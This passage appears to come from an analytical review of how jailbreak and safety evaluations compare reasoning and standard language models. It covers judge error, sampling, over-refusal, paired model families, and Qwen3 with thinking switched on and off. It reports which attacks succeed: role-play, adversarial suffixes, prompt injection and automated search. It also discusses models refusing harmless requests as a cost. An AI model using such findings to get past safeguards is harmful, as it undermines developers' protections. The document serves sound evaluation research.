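Scoring that includes the reasoning trace works only if the judge can distinguish reasoning about harm from helping with it, and Qwen3Guard sometimes flagged traces that ended in a refusal. Li and colleagues report better labels from general Qwen3 models instructed to write a short reason before the label and to treat mere analysis of the request as safe.

The main results rely on nine votes per response from Qwen3Guard. If a judge wrongly flags a particular trace 20% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of nine will wrongly flag it only about 2% of the time. If the judge is wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 73% of the time. Voting therefore increases the error rate on traces that the judge misreads more than half the time.

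Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors can create a difference between equally safe models. The expected result of a test is

measured ASR = (true positive rate × true ASR) + (false positive rate × (1 − true ASR))

Suppose a standard model and a reasoning model both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% for both, meaning it flags 90% of their unsafe responses. Its false positive rate, the share of safe responses it wrongly flags, is 2% for the standard model and 8% for the reasoning model because the reasoning model's traces discuss harm. The measured ASRs are then 10.8% and 16.2%. Even a small false positive rate has a large effect because most responses to harmful prompts are safe.

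A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between their attack success rates (ASR). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model, which they say jailbreak studies rarely do. They also cite earlier work in which measured ASR varied with response length, possibly because of judge error. Length is one of the most obvious differences between reasoning and standard models.

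Human labels suggest that automated judges can make large errors. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human graders rated 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of test. They used a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers then ran four widely used automated judges on the responses and balanced the data so that half were harmful. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack.

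This overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use. The graders saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. For the same reason, the study can't measure how much harm the first judge missed. Its results do show that a flag is weak evidence of harm under some attacks. By the paper's counts, humans rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, or about 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.

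Replacing the judge can greatly change the result. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, ran 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older standard model, and scored the results with 19 different evaluators. For one automated search attack, the measured ASR ranged from 2% to 98%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Most of the general language models used as judges gave it 94% or higher, while a classifier built for this purpose gave it 18%. The general models' agreement doesn't prove them right, since they may make the same mistakes. For another attack, nearly every evaluator gave 50%.

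Newer judges differ less, but still enough to affect results. Latif and colleagues had two Anthropic models, Haiku and Opus, and an OpenAI GPT model judge the same responses. Haiku marked about 23% unsafe, GPT 16% and Opus 11%. Haiku was often the only judge to flag borderline explanations or long discussions of harmful topics, the kind of text that reasoning traces contain. Each judge was much more consistent with itself on repeated readings than with the other two.

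Latif and colleagues report that the three judges ranked training checkpoints in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. This agreement is more reassuring for comparisons between models that are far apart in safety than for close ones. Among the three checkpoints shown as an illustration, each judge rates a different one as the least safe. The benchmark can matter too. On SORRY-Bench, their main judge rated the small standard model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct slightly less safe than three commercial systems, while the benchmark's own judge rated it safer than all three.

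### Responses without an answer

A reasoning model can fail in a way that a standard model rarely does, which is to keep reasoning until it runs out of tokens. VibeThinker-3B did this often. On 1,200 AILuminate prompts it reached an answer only 765 times, a coverage of 63.8%, while every other model in that comparison had at least 94%. The judge found 140 unsafe answers. The resulting rate depends on what happens to the 435 missing ones:

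| Treatment of missing answers | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 140 / 765 | 18.3% |
| Counted as safe | 140 / 1,200 | 11.7% |
| Counted as unsafe | 575 / 1,200 | 47.9% |

The scoring choice reverses a comparison between a reasoning model and a standard one. The reasoning model VibeThinker-3B descends from Qwen2.5-3B, whose Instruct version answered every prompt and had an unsafe rate of 15.5%. Depending on the scoring, the same behaviour gives VibeThinker-3B an unsafe rate of 18.3%, which is higher than the Instruct model's, or 11.7%, which is lower.

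Latif and colleagues leave out missing answers because a model that never finishes hasn't refused. This is better than counting them as safe, but it assumes that the unfinished responses would have been unsafe about as often as the finished ones. Harder prompts might produce both more loops and more unsafe answers, or the loops might be unrelated to harm. Without such an assumption, the data establish only a range, from 11.7% to 47.9%.

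In this case, the decoding method caused the unfinished responses. The team had used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and the model got stuck repeating itself. Unfinished AILuminate and SORRY-Bench responses had a median length of about 58,000 characters, compared with 4,300 for finished ones. With random sampling, the same model answered 97.1% of the time on a set of 200 prompts, despite a lower token limit.

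Commercial systems have a related problem, because they sometimes return nothing or block a request before the model's answer can be judged. Latif and colleagues scored such cases as safe. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, these cases made up 17.6% of the AILuminate prompts, and leaving them out raises the unsafe rate from 2.5% to 3.0%. The difference is small, but the blocks reflect OpenAI's filters as well as the model. The team also capped output at 1,024 tokens, so some replies may have been empty because hidden reasoning used up the limit.

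Token limits can favour either type of model. A low limit may stop a standard model before it writes much harmful text, and may stop a reasoning model before it answers at all. Li and colleagues allowed every model 8,192 tokens, on the grounds that most responses in safety tests are short. Latif and colleagues allowed their open reasoning models 12,000 tokens and the standard Olmo models 1,024. Readers need to know what share of responses hit the limit to judge whether it affected the results.

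### Decoding settings and repeated tries

For single responses, moderate changes in temperature seem to have little effect. Latif and colleagues varied the temperature of a standard Olmo 3 model, and its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% up to a temperature of 1.0, then rose to 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, the benchmark's own judge scored no responses as compliant, but this isn't evidence of safety because the output had degenerated into nonsense.

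The number of tries matters far more. If each response to a prompt is unsafe with probability p, the chance that at least one of K responses is unsafe is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten tries will succeed about 40% of the time. A test that gives a standard model one try per prompt and a reasoning model ten would therefore make the reasoning model look far weaker even if the two were identical. Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison of two attacks, which gave one attack 392 tries and the other a single try. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%.

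Temperature has a larger effect when each prompt gets many tries. In another experiment with Llama 2, the jailbreak success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had almost never worked had a small chance of working, and 49 tries are often enough for one to succeed.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mislabel a safe response as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and those errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 safe responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that much of the apparent success of an attack based on repeated sampling came from such errors.

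### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of prompts. If a model gives 10 unsafe responses to 200 prompts, its ASR is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. This is the Wilson interval, which Latif and colleagues use:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p = 0.05, n = 200 and z = 1.96. A second model with 20 unsafe responses would have an ASR of 10% and an interval from 6.6% to 14.9%. Its rate is twice as high, yet the intervals overlap.

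Overlapping confidence intervals don't settle whether two models differ, because both models usually answer the same prompts. The exact McNemar test accounts for this by using only the prompts on which one model was safe and the other unsafe. For example, one model might fail on 10 prompts and the other on 20. If the second model's failures include all 10 of the first's, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. If the models fail on entirely different prompts, the figure is about 10%. The attack success rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart if a study reports only the rates.

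A large number of prompts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. SORRY-Bench's 9,236 prompts come from about 440 requests, each included in its original form and in 20 rewritten versions. A model that mishandles one version of a request is likely to mishandle others, so the results are more uncertain than they would be with 9,236 independent prompts.

Repeating the same test can also change the result. Latif and colleagues ran 200 prompts through VibeThinker-3B and a retrained version of it, then repeated the test with the same recorded settings. The retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. Greedy decoding should in principle give the same output each time, but tiny numerical differences can change one token, and the rest of a long response then diverges. Reasoning models are probably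 more exposed to this because they write more tokens before answering. For its main result, the team switched to eight sampled responses per prompt. This reduces the randomness within each prompt, but reducing the uncertainty from the choice of prompts requires more prompts.

### Severity

An ASR gives the same weight to a vague, hedged answer and a complete set of instructions. Suppose two models each give 10 unsafe responses to 200 prompts. On the five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the first model's unsafe responses could all score 3 (partial compliance with caveats), while the second's all score 5. With a threshold of 3, both models have an ASR of 5%. Raising the threshold to 4 would reduce the first model's ASR to zero.

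This could hide a disadvantage of reasoning models, since Zhou and colleagues found that these models' unsafe answers tended to be more useful to the person asking. Severity scores would pick up the difference if they measured usefulness, but not all do. The graders for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still get a 5. StrongREJECT's scoring rewards specific and convincing answers, which is closer to measuring usefulness but doesn't test whether the instructions work.

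An average severity score is also limited, because many slightly unsafe responses can produce the same average as a few very dangerous ones. The distribution of grades is more informative than either the average or the ASR.

### Over-refusal

Comparisons of ASR should also account for how often each model refuses harmless requests. If model A has an ASR of 5% and refuses 2% of harmless requests, while model B has an ASR of 3% and refuses 30%, B is harder to misuse but much less useful. One model is clearly ahead only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one.

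Many comparisons don't report over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues used all of XSTest, including its harmless prompts, but report no over-refusal rate. The safety gap between GPT-OSS and the other models in their survey could therefore come partly from a greater readiness to refuse. Latif and colleagues included 32 harmless requests but scored refusals as safe, so their results couldn't reveal over-refusal. They acknowledge this and recommend a separate test such as XSTest.

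Over-refusal rates need the same care as attack success rates. Zhou and colleagues reported rates of 7.2% for o3-mini and 2.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which would be 18 and 5 refusals out of 250 harmless prompts. The 95% intervals would then be about 4.6% to 11.1% for o3-mini and 0.9% to 4.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

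- Find out whether the judge read the answer, the trace or both. If users can see the traces, look for both the answer-only and the trace-inclusive rate.
- Look for the judge's error rates on each model's own responses, measured against human labels. Failing that, see whether a second judge gives the same order.
- Check how many responses had no answer, and recalculate the rate with those counted as safe and as unsafe.
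- Make sure that both models had the same number of tries per prompt and enough tokens to finish.
- Look for confidence intervals and a paired test, and count the distinct requests behind the prompts.
- Read the result for each model before the average.
- See how harmful the unsafe answers were, and what the severity grades measured.
- Look for the refusal rate on harmless requests under the same settings.

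## Reasoning and standard models from the same family

Comparing a reasoning model with a standard model from the same family gives better evidence of how reasoning affects jailbreak resistance than the survey's ranking does, because the two models usually share an architecture and most of their pretraining.

In most tested pairs, the reasoning model complies with plain harmful requests more often than the standard model. Results for jailbreaks are mixed. Two teams separately tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the distilled 70B reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. The reasoning model was worse at refusing plain harmful requests but better at resisting jailbreaks.

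### How closely the pairs match

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran the same attacks on three pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and a standard model from the same family. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often Qwen and Llama models refused before and after reasoning training. Zhou and colleagues tested two pairs and o3-mini, and Latif and colleagues followed the two branches of Olmo 3 through their training stages.

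| Standard model | Reasoning model | Main differences besides the trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Separate later training from one base model |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Think | Different data and objectives after the base model |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Extra fine-tuning by DeepSeek |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker-7B | Extra fine-tuning by another team |
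| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B | Extra fine-tuning by other teams |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | The standard model specializes in code |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | Size, and later training by NVIDIA |

Each distilled model in the table started from the finished standard model, which had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. If a distilled model refuses less often than the standard one, the extra training must be the cause. These pairs therefore isolate the effect of that training better than most of the distillation comparisons in the survey of 32 models.

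The last two pairs, both from Krishna and colleagues, are the least closely matched. Training a model to write code may make it write harmful code more readily, whether or not it reasons. The Llama pair differs in both size and developer. It is also unclear which standard models the team ran. Their model list names DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but its links lead to V3-0324, an update released after R1, and to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is a generation older. If the team tested the linked models, part of any gap could come from changes in safety practice between releases.

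### Plain harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested plain requests with StrongREJECT, leaving out its jailbreaks, and tested jailbreaks with a separate collection, WildJailbreak. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. The table below shows the share of prompts not refused, calculated from their reported refusal rates, so lower is safer.

| Standard → reasoning | Plain requests not refused | Jailbreaks not refused |
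|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → OpenThinker-7B | 4.8% → 62.7% | 89.3% → 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → OpenThinker-32B | 5.0% → 54.0% | 86.7% → 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1.1-32B | 5.0% → 50.6% | 86.7% → 95.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 80.5% → 71.8% |

All four reasoning models refused fewer plain requests than the models they came from. The three Qwen descendants went from refusing nearly everything to refusing half or less. The Llama model's refusal rate fell much less, which is surprising because the survey found a 51-point rise in attack success rate for nearly the same pair. However, the survey had added encouraging text and counted unsafe traces as successes. The distilled Llama model may still refuse most plain requests but comply when given a little encouragement.

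Zhao and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, which learned to reason mainly through large-scale reinforcement learning. They could not compare it with an earlier version because its developer had not released one. QwQ-32B failed to refuse 5.0% of the plain requests, the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. So a Qwen model of this size can write long reasoning traces and still refuse plain requests as often as a standard model, and the losses in OpenThinker and s1.1 probably come from how those models were made.

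Zhou and colleagues used harder and more specialized requests. They report some results as safety rates, which are converted here to unsafe rates.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench: 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1% | 54.0% | 61.2% | 48.4% | 29.9% |
| MITRE: 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 19.1% |
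| Code interpreter: 500 requests to misuse a tool that runs code | 29.6% | 56.8% | 17.8% | 50.4% | 4.6% |
| Spear phishing: 200 simulated conversations | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| WildGuard: 810 jailbreak prompts | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompt injection: 251 cases | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% | 15.5% |

The distilled Llama model was less safe than the original on each of the first four tests. Within AIR-Bench, the original was more than 20 points safer on categories such as security risks, but the distilled model was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

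R1 was almost 13 points safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, but much less safe with the code interpreter. This may be because DeepSeek's safety training for R1 covered ordinary policy violations better than requests to run code. Zhou and colleagues suspect that R1 had too little safety training, especially in certain categories.

The reasoning model o3-mini was also the safest under jailbreaks and prompt injection. The study did not include a standard OpenAI model for comparison, and OpenAI does not disclose all of its safeguards, so the result mostly shows how much two developers' reasoning models can differ in safety.

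Malware is an exception to the general pattern for plain requests. When Krishna and colleagues asked directly for malicious code, all three reasoning models they tested complied less often than their standard counterparts. R1 complied 64.2% of the time and V3 89.5%. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for the same two models on requests for help with cyberattacks. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, and either could explain the disagreement.

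### Jailbreaks

The standard models in Zhao and colleagues' study refused fewer than 20% of the jailbreaks, so their refusal rates could not fall much further. The two 32B reasoning models still did 7 to 8 points worse than their standard counterparts. OpenThinker-7B did slightly better than its starting model, and the distilled Llama model did almost 9 points better.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar drop for the same Llama pair, from 82.1% to 74.6%. With 810 prompts, sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The two results are not fully independent, because overlapping teams wrote the two collections of jailbreaks and both studies used GPT-4o as the judge. They are still fairly good evidence that this model gained some resistance to this style of jailbreak but became somewhat less ready to refuse plain requests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced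 safety "consistently in all the safety tests", but their own jailbreak result contradicts this.

R1 also resisted these jailbreaks better than V3, by more than 10 points, but its attack success rate was still very high at 73.9%. A general tendency to refuse more doesn't seem to explain either improvement, because each reasoning model refused, fully or partly, only five more of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts than its standard counterpart. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's reasoning identified the danger in some disguised requests. In others, it identified the danger but continued anyway, accepted the disguise, or didn't address safety.

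The reasoning models did worse, however, on direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions meant to override the ones the model is supposed to follow. The attack success rate rose from 15.8% for Llama 3.3 to 33.7% for its distilled version, and from 26.5% for V3 to 34.7% for R1. When the instructions were hidden in other material, such as a document the model had to process, the reasoning and standard models did about equally badly. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but a model can fail a prompt injection test by following the wrong person's instructions, even if it writes nothing harmful.

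### Three pairs and 35 probes

Krishna and colleagues used garak, an open-source tool that runs collections of known attacks against a language model. They ran 35 of its probes, each a set of prompts built around one attack, three times on each of six models. They counted a response as a successful attack only if it complied fully.

The average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the standard ones. Each cell below gives the standard model's rate first and the reasoning model's second.

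| Category | Probes | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 17 | 26.0 → 26.2 | 26.1 → 31.3 | 59.6 → 65.9 | 37.6 → 41.5 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 52.0 → 52.6 | 68.1 → 54.1 | 82.0 → 68.0 | 67.4 → 58.2 |
| Malware generation | 4 | 89.5 → 64.2 | 88.6 → 61.7 | 75.1 → 70.6 | 84.4 → 65.5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 37.2 → 0.0 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 50.0 → 1.1 | 33.1 → 4.4 |
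| Terminal control codes | 2 | 59.2 → 55.2 | 55.4 → 62.1 | 33.7 → 42.3 | 49.4 → 53.2 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 0.0 → 47.4 | 0.0 → 42.3 | 23.1 → 0.0 | 7.7 → 29.9 |
| Automated search | 1 | 3.7 → 81.5 | 40.7 → 81.5 | 48.1 → 25.9 | 30.8 → 63.0 |
| All | 35 | 39.1 → 34.9 | 38.8 → 39.1 | 58.6 → 53.5 | 45.5 → 42.5 |

Cross-site scripting probes test whether the model will output code that a web browser would run, which could leak a user's data. The control-code probes test whether it will output characters that can manipulate a terminal. An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply.

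The three-point advantage for reasoning models depends almost entirely on the cross-site scripting probes. Each category contributes

(number of probes / 35) × (reasoning rate − standard rate)

to the overall gap. For cross-site scripting, that is 4/35 × (4.4 − 33.1), or about −3.3 points. The other 31 probes nearly cancel out. If the seven categories counted equally, the result would reverse, with 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the standard ones.

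Cross-site scripting is also very different from jailbreaking in the sense of getting a model to do something its safety training forbids. The closest categories are role-play, suffixes and automated search. Over those 19 probes, the average attack success rate is about 42% for the reasoning models and 36% for the standard ones. Adding the six prompt-injection probes narrows the gap to about 46% against 43%. On jailbreaks, then, the study is mild evidence against the claim that reasoning models are more resistant, though people might cite it in support.

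That evidence is narrow too. Seventeen of the 19 probes are versions of one kind of role-play, on which R1 and V3 were practically equal. The most dramatic results come from the other two. All the automated-search rates are whole multiples of 1/27, which suggests that each is based on only 27 scored responses. R1's 81.5% would then be 22 of 27, and V3's 3.7% would be 1 of 27. That difference is too big to be explained by chance, but the 27 responses probably came from about nine prompts sampled three times each, and nine prompts are too few to represent automated search as a whole. The suffix rates are whole multiples of 1/78, which suggests 78 scored responses.

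Krishna and colleagues suggest that suffix attacks work on reasoning models because these models interpret everything in the prompt, while standard models disregard the strange text at the end. They present this as a guess and did not check it against the traces. Nemotron's results count against it, because the suffixes never worked on the reasoning model but worked on its standard counterpart 23.1% of the time. The researchers also attribute much of the overall difference between the two groups to failures on suffix and automated-search attacks, but those failures shift the average in the opposite direction by about 1.6 points.

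### Whether the unsafe answers do more harm

Zhou and colleagues found, partly from tests on AIR-Bench, that the reasoning models' unsafe answers are more useful to an attacker. On that benchmark, two reward models trained to predict how helpful a person would find a response generally scored the reasoning models higher in both pairs.

This is some evidence that the reasoning models' failures are worse. However, reward models can give higher scores to long, well-organized text, and the team noted that the reasoning models' answers were more detailed and structured. Nobody checked whether the extra detail was correct or would help someone carry out the request.

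The phishing test gets closer to measuring actual skill. The model under test tried to deceive another language model playing the victim, and Llama 3.3 graded its persuasion, rapport and argumentation from 0 to 5. The average score rose from 1.61 for Llama 3.3 to 1.96 for the distilled version, and from 2.17 for V3 to 2.89 for R1. R1's largest gain was in persuasion, from 2.58 to 3.78. Almost every model attacked in almost every conversation, so differences in refusal can't account for much of this. (The exception was o3-mini, which rarely attacked and scored 0.15.)

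Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model potentially more harmful when it answers an unsafe question. Their scores support this within each pair but not across pairs, since V3, a standard model, scored higher than the distilled Llama model, which reasons. General ability probably matters at least as much as producing a reasoning trace. One of the graded models was derived from the grader, and a simulated victim may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

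### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Olmo 3 comparison is the most informative about when in training a gap appears, because the Allen Institute released the model from every stage of both branches. Latif and colleagues tested the 7B versions on plain requests from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged only the final answers.

| Stage | SORRY-Bench: Instruct | SORRY-Bench: Think | AILuminate: Instruct | AILuminate: Think |
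|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (final model) | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Both final models were much safer than their shared base model, which gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts and 35.4% of AILuminate prompts. But the final Think model gave unsafe answers to 16 more of the 436 SORRY-Bench prompts and 67 more of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts than the final Instruct model. The 95% intervals for the difference are 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 3.7 to 7.5 on AILuminate. The AILuminate result is very unlikely to be chance. The SORRY-Bench result (p = 0.009) just misses the stricter threshold the team calculated to account for six such comparisons.

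Most of this gap was already there after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. On AILuminate it was 9.0 points after supervised fine-tuning, 9.3 after preference training and 5.5 after reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench it was 5.9, 6.9 and 3.7 points. These results fit poorly with the theory that reasoning models comply because reinforcement learning taught them to treat every request as a problem to solve. In Olmo 3, the gap appeared when the Think model learned from worked traces, and it shrank during reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, it shrank partly because the Instruct model got slightly worse.

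The Allen Institute also trained five experimental models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the earlier stages. They offer another check on the same theory. Training on mathematics alone barely changed the unsafe rate, which fell slightly to 35.1% on SORRY-Bench and rose slightly to 39.2% on AILuminate. Training on instruction following lowered the rates to 10.3% and 13.9%, while training on general tasks raised them to 55.7% and 59.3%. These results show that the effect of reinforcement learning on unsafe answers depends heavily on which tasks are rewarded. They can't show whether it erodes refusals, because none of these models had learned to refuse first.

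The size of the Olmo gap is uncertain. The Instruct models' much lower token limit may have cut off some harmful text. When Latif and colleagues ran the first Instruct model a second time, its SORRY-Bench rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0%, a change about a quarter as large as the 3.7-point gap between the final models. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the final models' rates were much higher, at 24.1% for Instruct and 34.6% for Think, a gap of 10.5 points in the same direction. The comparison also didn't test any jailbreaks.

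### Nine models side by side

Latif and colleagues also audited nine models from several families. The first two columns of figures are unsafe rates on plain requests. The last two come from SORRY-Bench requests rewritten in 20 ways, including persuasion, changes of writing style, ciphers and translation. SORRY-Bench's own judge scored those, and it flags more responses than Haiku does, so the two pairs of columns aren't directly comparable.

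| Model | Kind | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench | Rewritten, average | Rewritten, worst style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Commercial | 2.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 26.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commercial | 3.2% | 5.5% | 21.0% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Commercial | 4.3% | 4.8% | 19.7% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Standard | 10.8% | 5.7% | 32.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Standard | 15.5% | 12.3% | 38.0% | 94.3% |
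| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Standard | 21.8% | 19.3% | 44.4% | 94.4% |
| VibeThinker-3B | Reasoning | 18.3% | 14.5% | 29.0% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reasoning | 55.2% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 91.0% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.6% | 58.4% | 98.0% |

The unsafe rates of small open reasoning models and standard models overlap. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, had lower unsafe rates than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a standard model, on both sets of plain requests. However, VibeThinker left many prompts unanswered, and its rates count only the answers it gave. Among the commercial systems, Latif and colleagues ran both Claude models with adaptive thinking, which lets the model vary how much it reasons, so reasoning models appear near both the top and the bottom of the table.

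The audit contains another near pair, VibeThinker-3B and its ancestor Qwen2.5-3B. The later test sampled eight responses per prompt, which largely avoided the problem of missing answers. In that test, 16.6% of VibeThinker-3B's answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's. The order flipped on the rewritten requests, where Qwen2.5-3B averaged 88.4% across the persuasion styles and VibeThinker-3B's worst result in any style was 58.8%.

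Unfinished responses could account for some of that. VibeThinker-3B failed to reach an answer on about 18% of plain SORRY-Bench requests. If it failed equally often in its worst style, and every missing answer would have been unsafe, its rate of unsafe responses there would be about 77%, still below Qwen's average for persuasion. This resembles the Llama result, in which the reasoning model was weaker on plain requests but stronger against some disguised ones. The pattern doesn't hold for the smaller models, as both 1.5B reasoning models were less safe than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on plain requests and, on average, on rewritten ones.

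*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers 26 models and reports that reasoning models tend to be more fragile than standard ones when facing risks that reasoning creates. A test built around such risks is likely to be harder for reasoning models, so this finding may not apply to ordinary jailbreaks.

### What the pairs rule out

Pretraining, architecture and size can't explain a gap between the models in a close pair. In the before-and-after pairs, differences in the original refusal training can't explain it either. For example, the Qwen model that OpenThinker-7B came from refused 95% of plain harmful requests, so Qwen neglecting safety doesn't explain why OpenThinker-7B fails to refuse most of them.

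These four studies don't rule out the rest of the later training as a cause of weaker refusals. When a developer fine-tunes a standard model on reasoning traces, the model learns to write a trace, but it also gets thousands of new examples that may contain few refusals or none. Earlier work cited by Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data without any reasoning can also weaken refusals. None of the four studies includes a control in which a second copy of the standard model is fine-tuned on the same questions and answers with the traces removed. If that copy lost its refusals to the same extent, the traces would not be the cause.

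The Olmo branches have a similar problem, although someone could use their published recipes to retrain both with the same safety examples. The results from Krishna and colleagues' pairs have even more possible explanations, because the models in each pair differ in size, developer or specialty as well as reasoning.

Whatever the cause, the share of plain harmful requests that the model failed to refuse more than doubled between the standard and reasoning versions of Llama, and rose more than tenfold for OpenThinker-7B. The standard model's safety record is therefore a poor guide to the reasoning version, which needs its own tests on both plain requests and jailbreaks.

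## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Even closely matched models differ in their later training, which could explain a gap in safety between them. Switching a hybrid model's thinking on and off avoids this problem, because both runs use the same trained model. In Qwen3, the family that researchers test most often, the switch is part of the chat format. With thinking off, the software supplies an empty reasoning section and the model goes straight to its answer.

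Besides the survey of 32 models, five studies used this switch on Qwen3. Four found that thinking made the models less safe in nearly every comparison. Two of those four clearly scored only the final answer, and in them thinking raised the share of unsafe answers by about 2 to 11 percentage points. The fifth found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but made the smallest and largest less safe.

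### Plain harmful requests

Latif and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models 1,636 plain requests from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Each model answered every request once with thinking on and once with it off, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and the reasoning traces separately.

| Model size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Paired difference in points (95% interval) | Paired difference if unsafe traces also count |
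|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | +10.0 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | +13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | +6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | +5.2 |

The paired differences for answers use only prompts that the model answered in both modes, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the first two columns of rates. Missing answers can't explain the pattern, because the models answered at least 98% of the prompts with thinking on, and all four would still look less safe in that mode if every missing answer counted as safe.

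The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance at the three smaller sizes. At 8B the evidence is borderline. The interval just excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0535.

At 8B, thinking produced a net increase of only 28 unsafe answers across 1,626 pairs, but many more answers changed. The p-value implies that roughly 110 prompts went from a safe answer to an unsafe one with thinking on, and roughly 85 went from unsafe to safe. Some of this is ordinary variation between two runs of a model, but the result is compatible with thinking often helping the model refuse and slightly more often leading it to comply.

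The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. On the AILuminate prompts, the 8B model's unsafe rate was 3.6% with thinking off and 9.1% with it on, according to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. On the SORRY-Bench prompts, the rates were 37.1% and 58.6%, according to that benchmark's own judge. Both judges agreed with Haiku on the direction of the effect at every model size. In some of the team's other tests, the SORRY-Bench judge read whole responses, including traces. If it did so here, unsafe traces would account for part of its 21.5-point gap.

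Latif and colleagues ran the 4B and 8B models compressed to four bits per weight. They used the same compression in both modes, so it shouldn't favour either one, but the gap between them might be different in the full-precision models.

Rewording the requests affected compliance more than thinking did. With thinking off, the most effective of 20 rewriting styles raised the 8B model's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench from 37.1% to 92.6%. With thinking on, the most effective style reached 98.0%. Attacks that succeed this often in both modes are of little use for measuring the difference between them.

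### Jailbreaks

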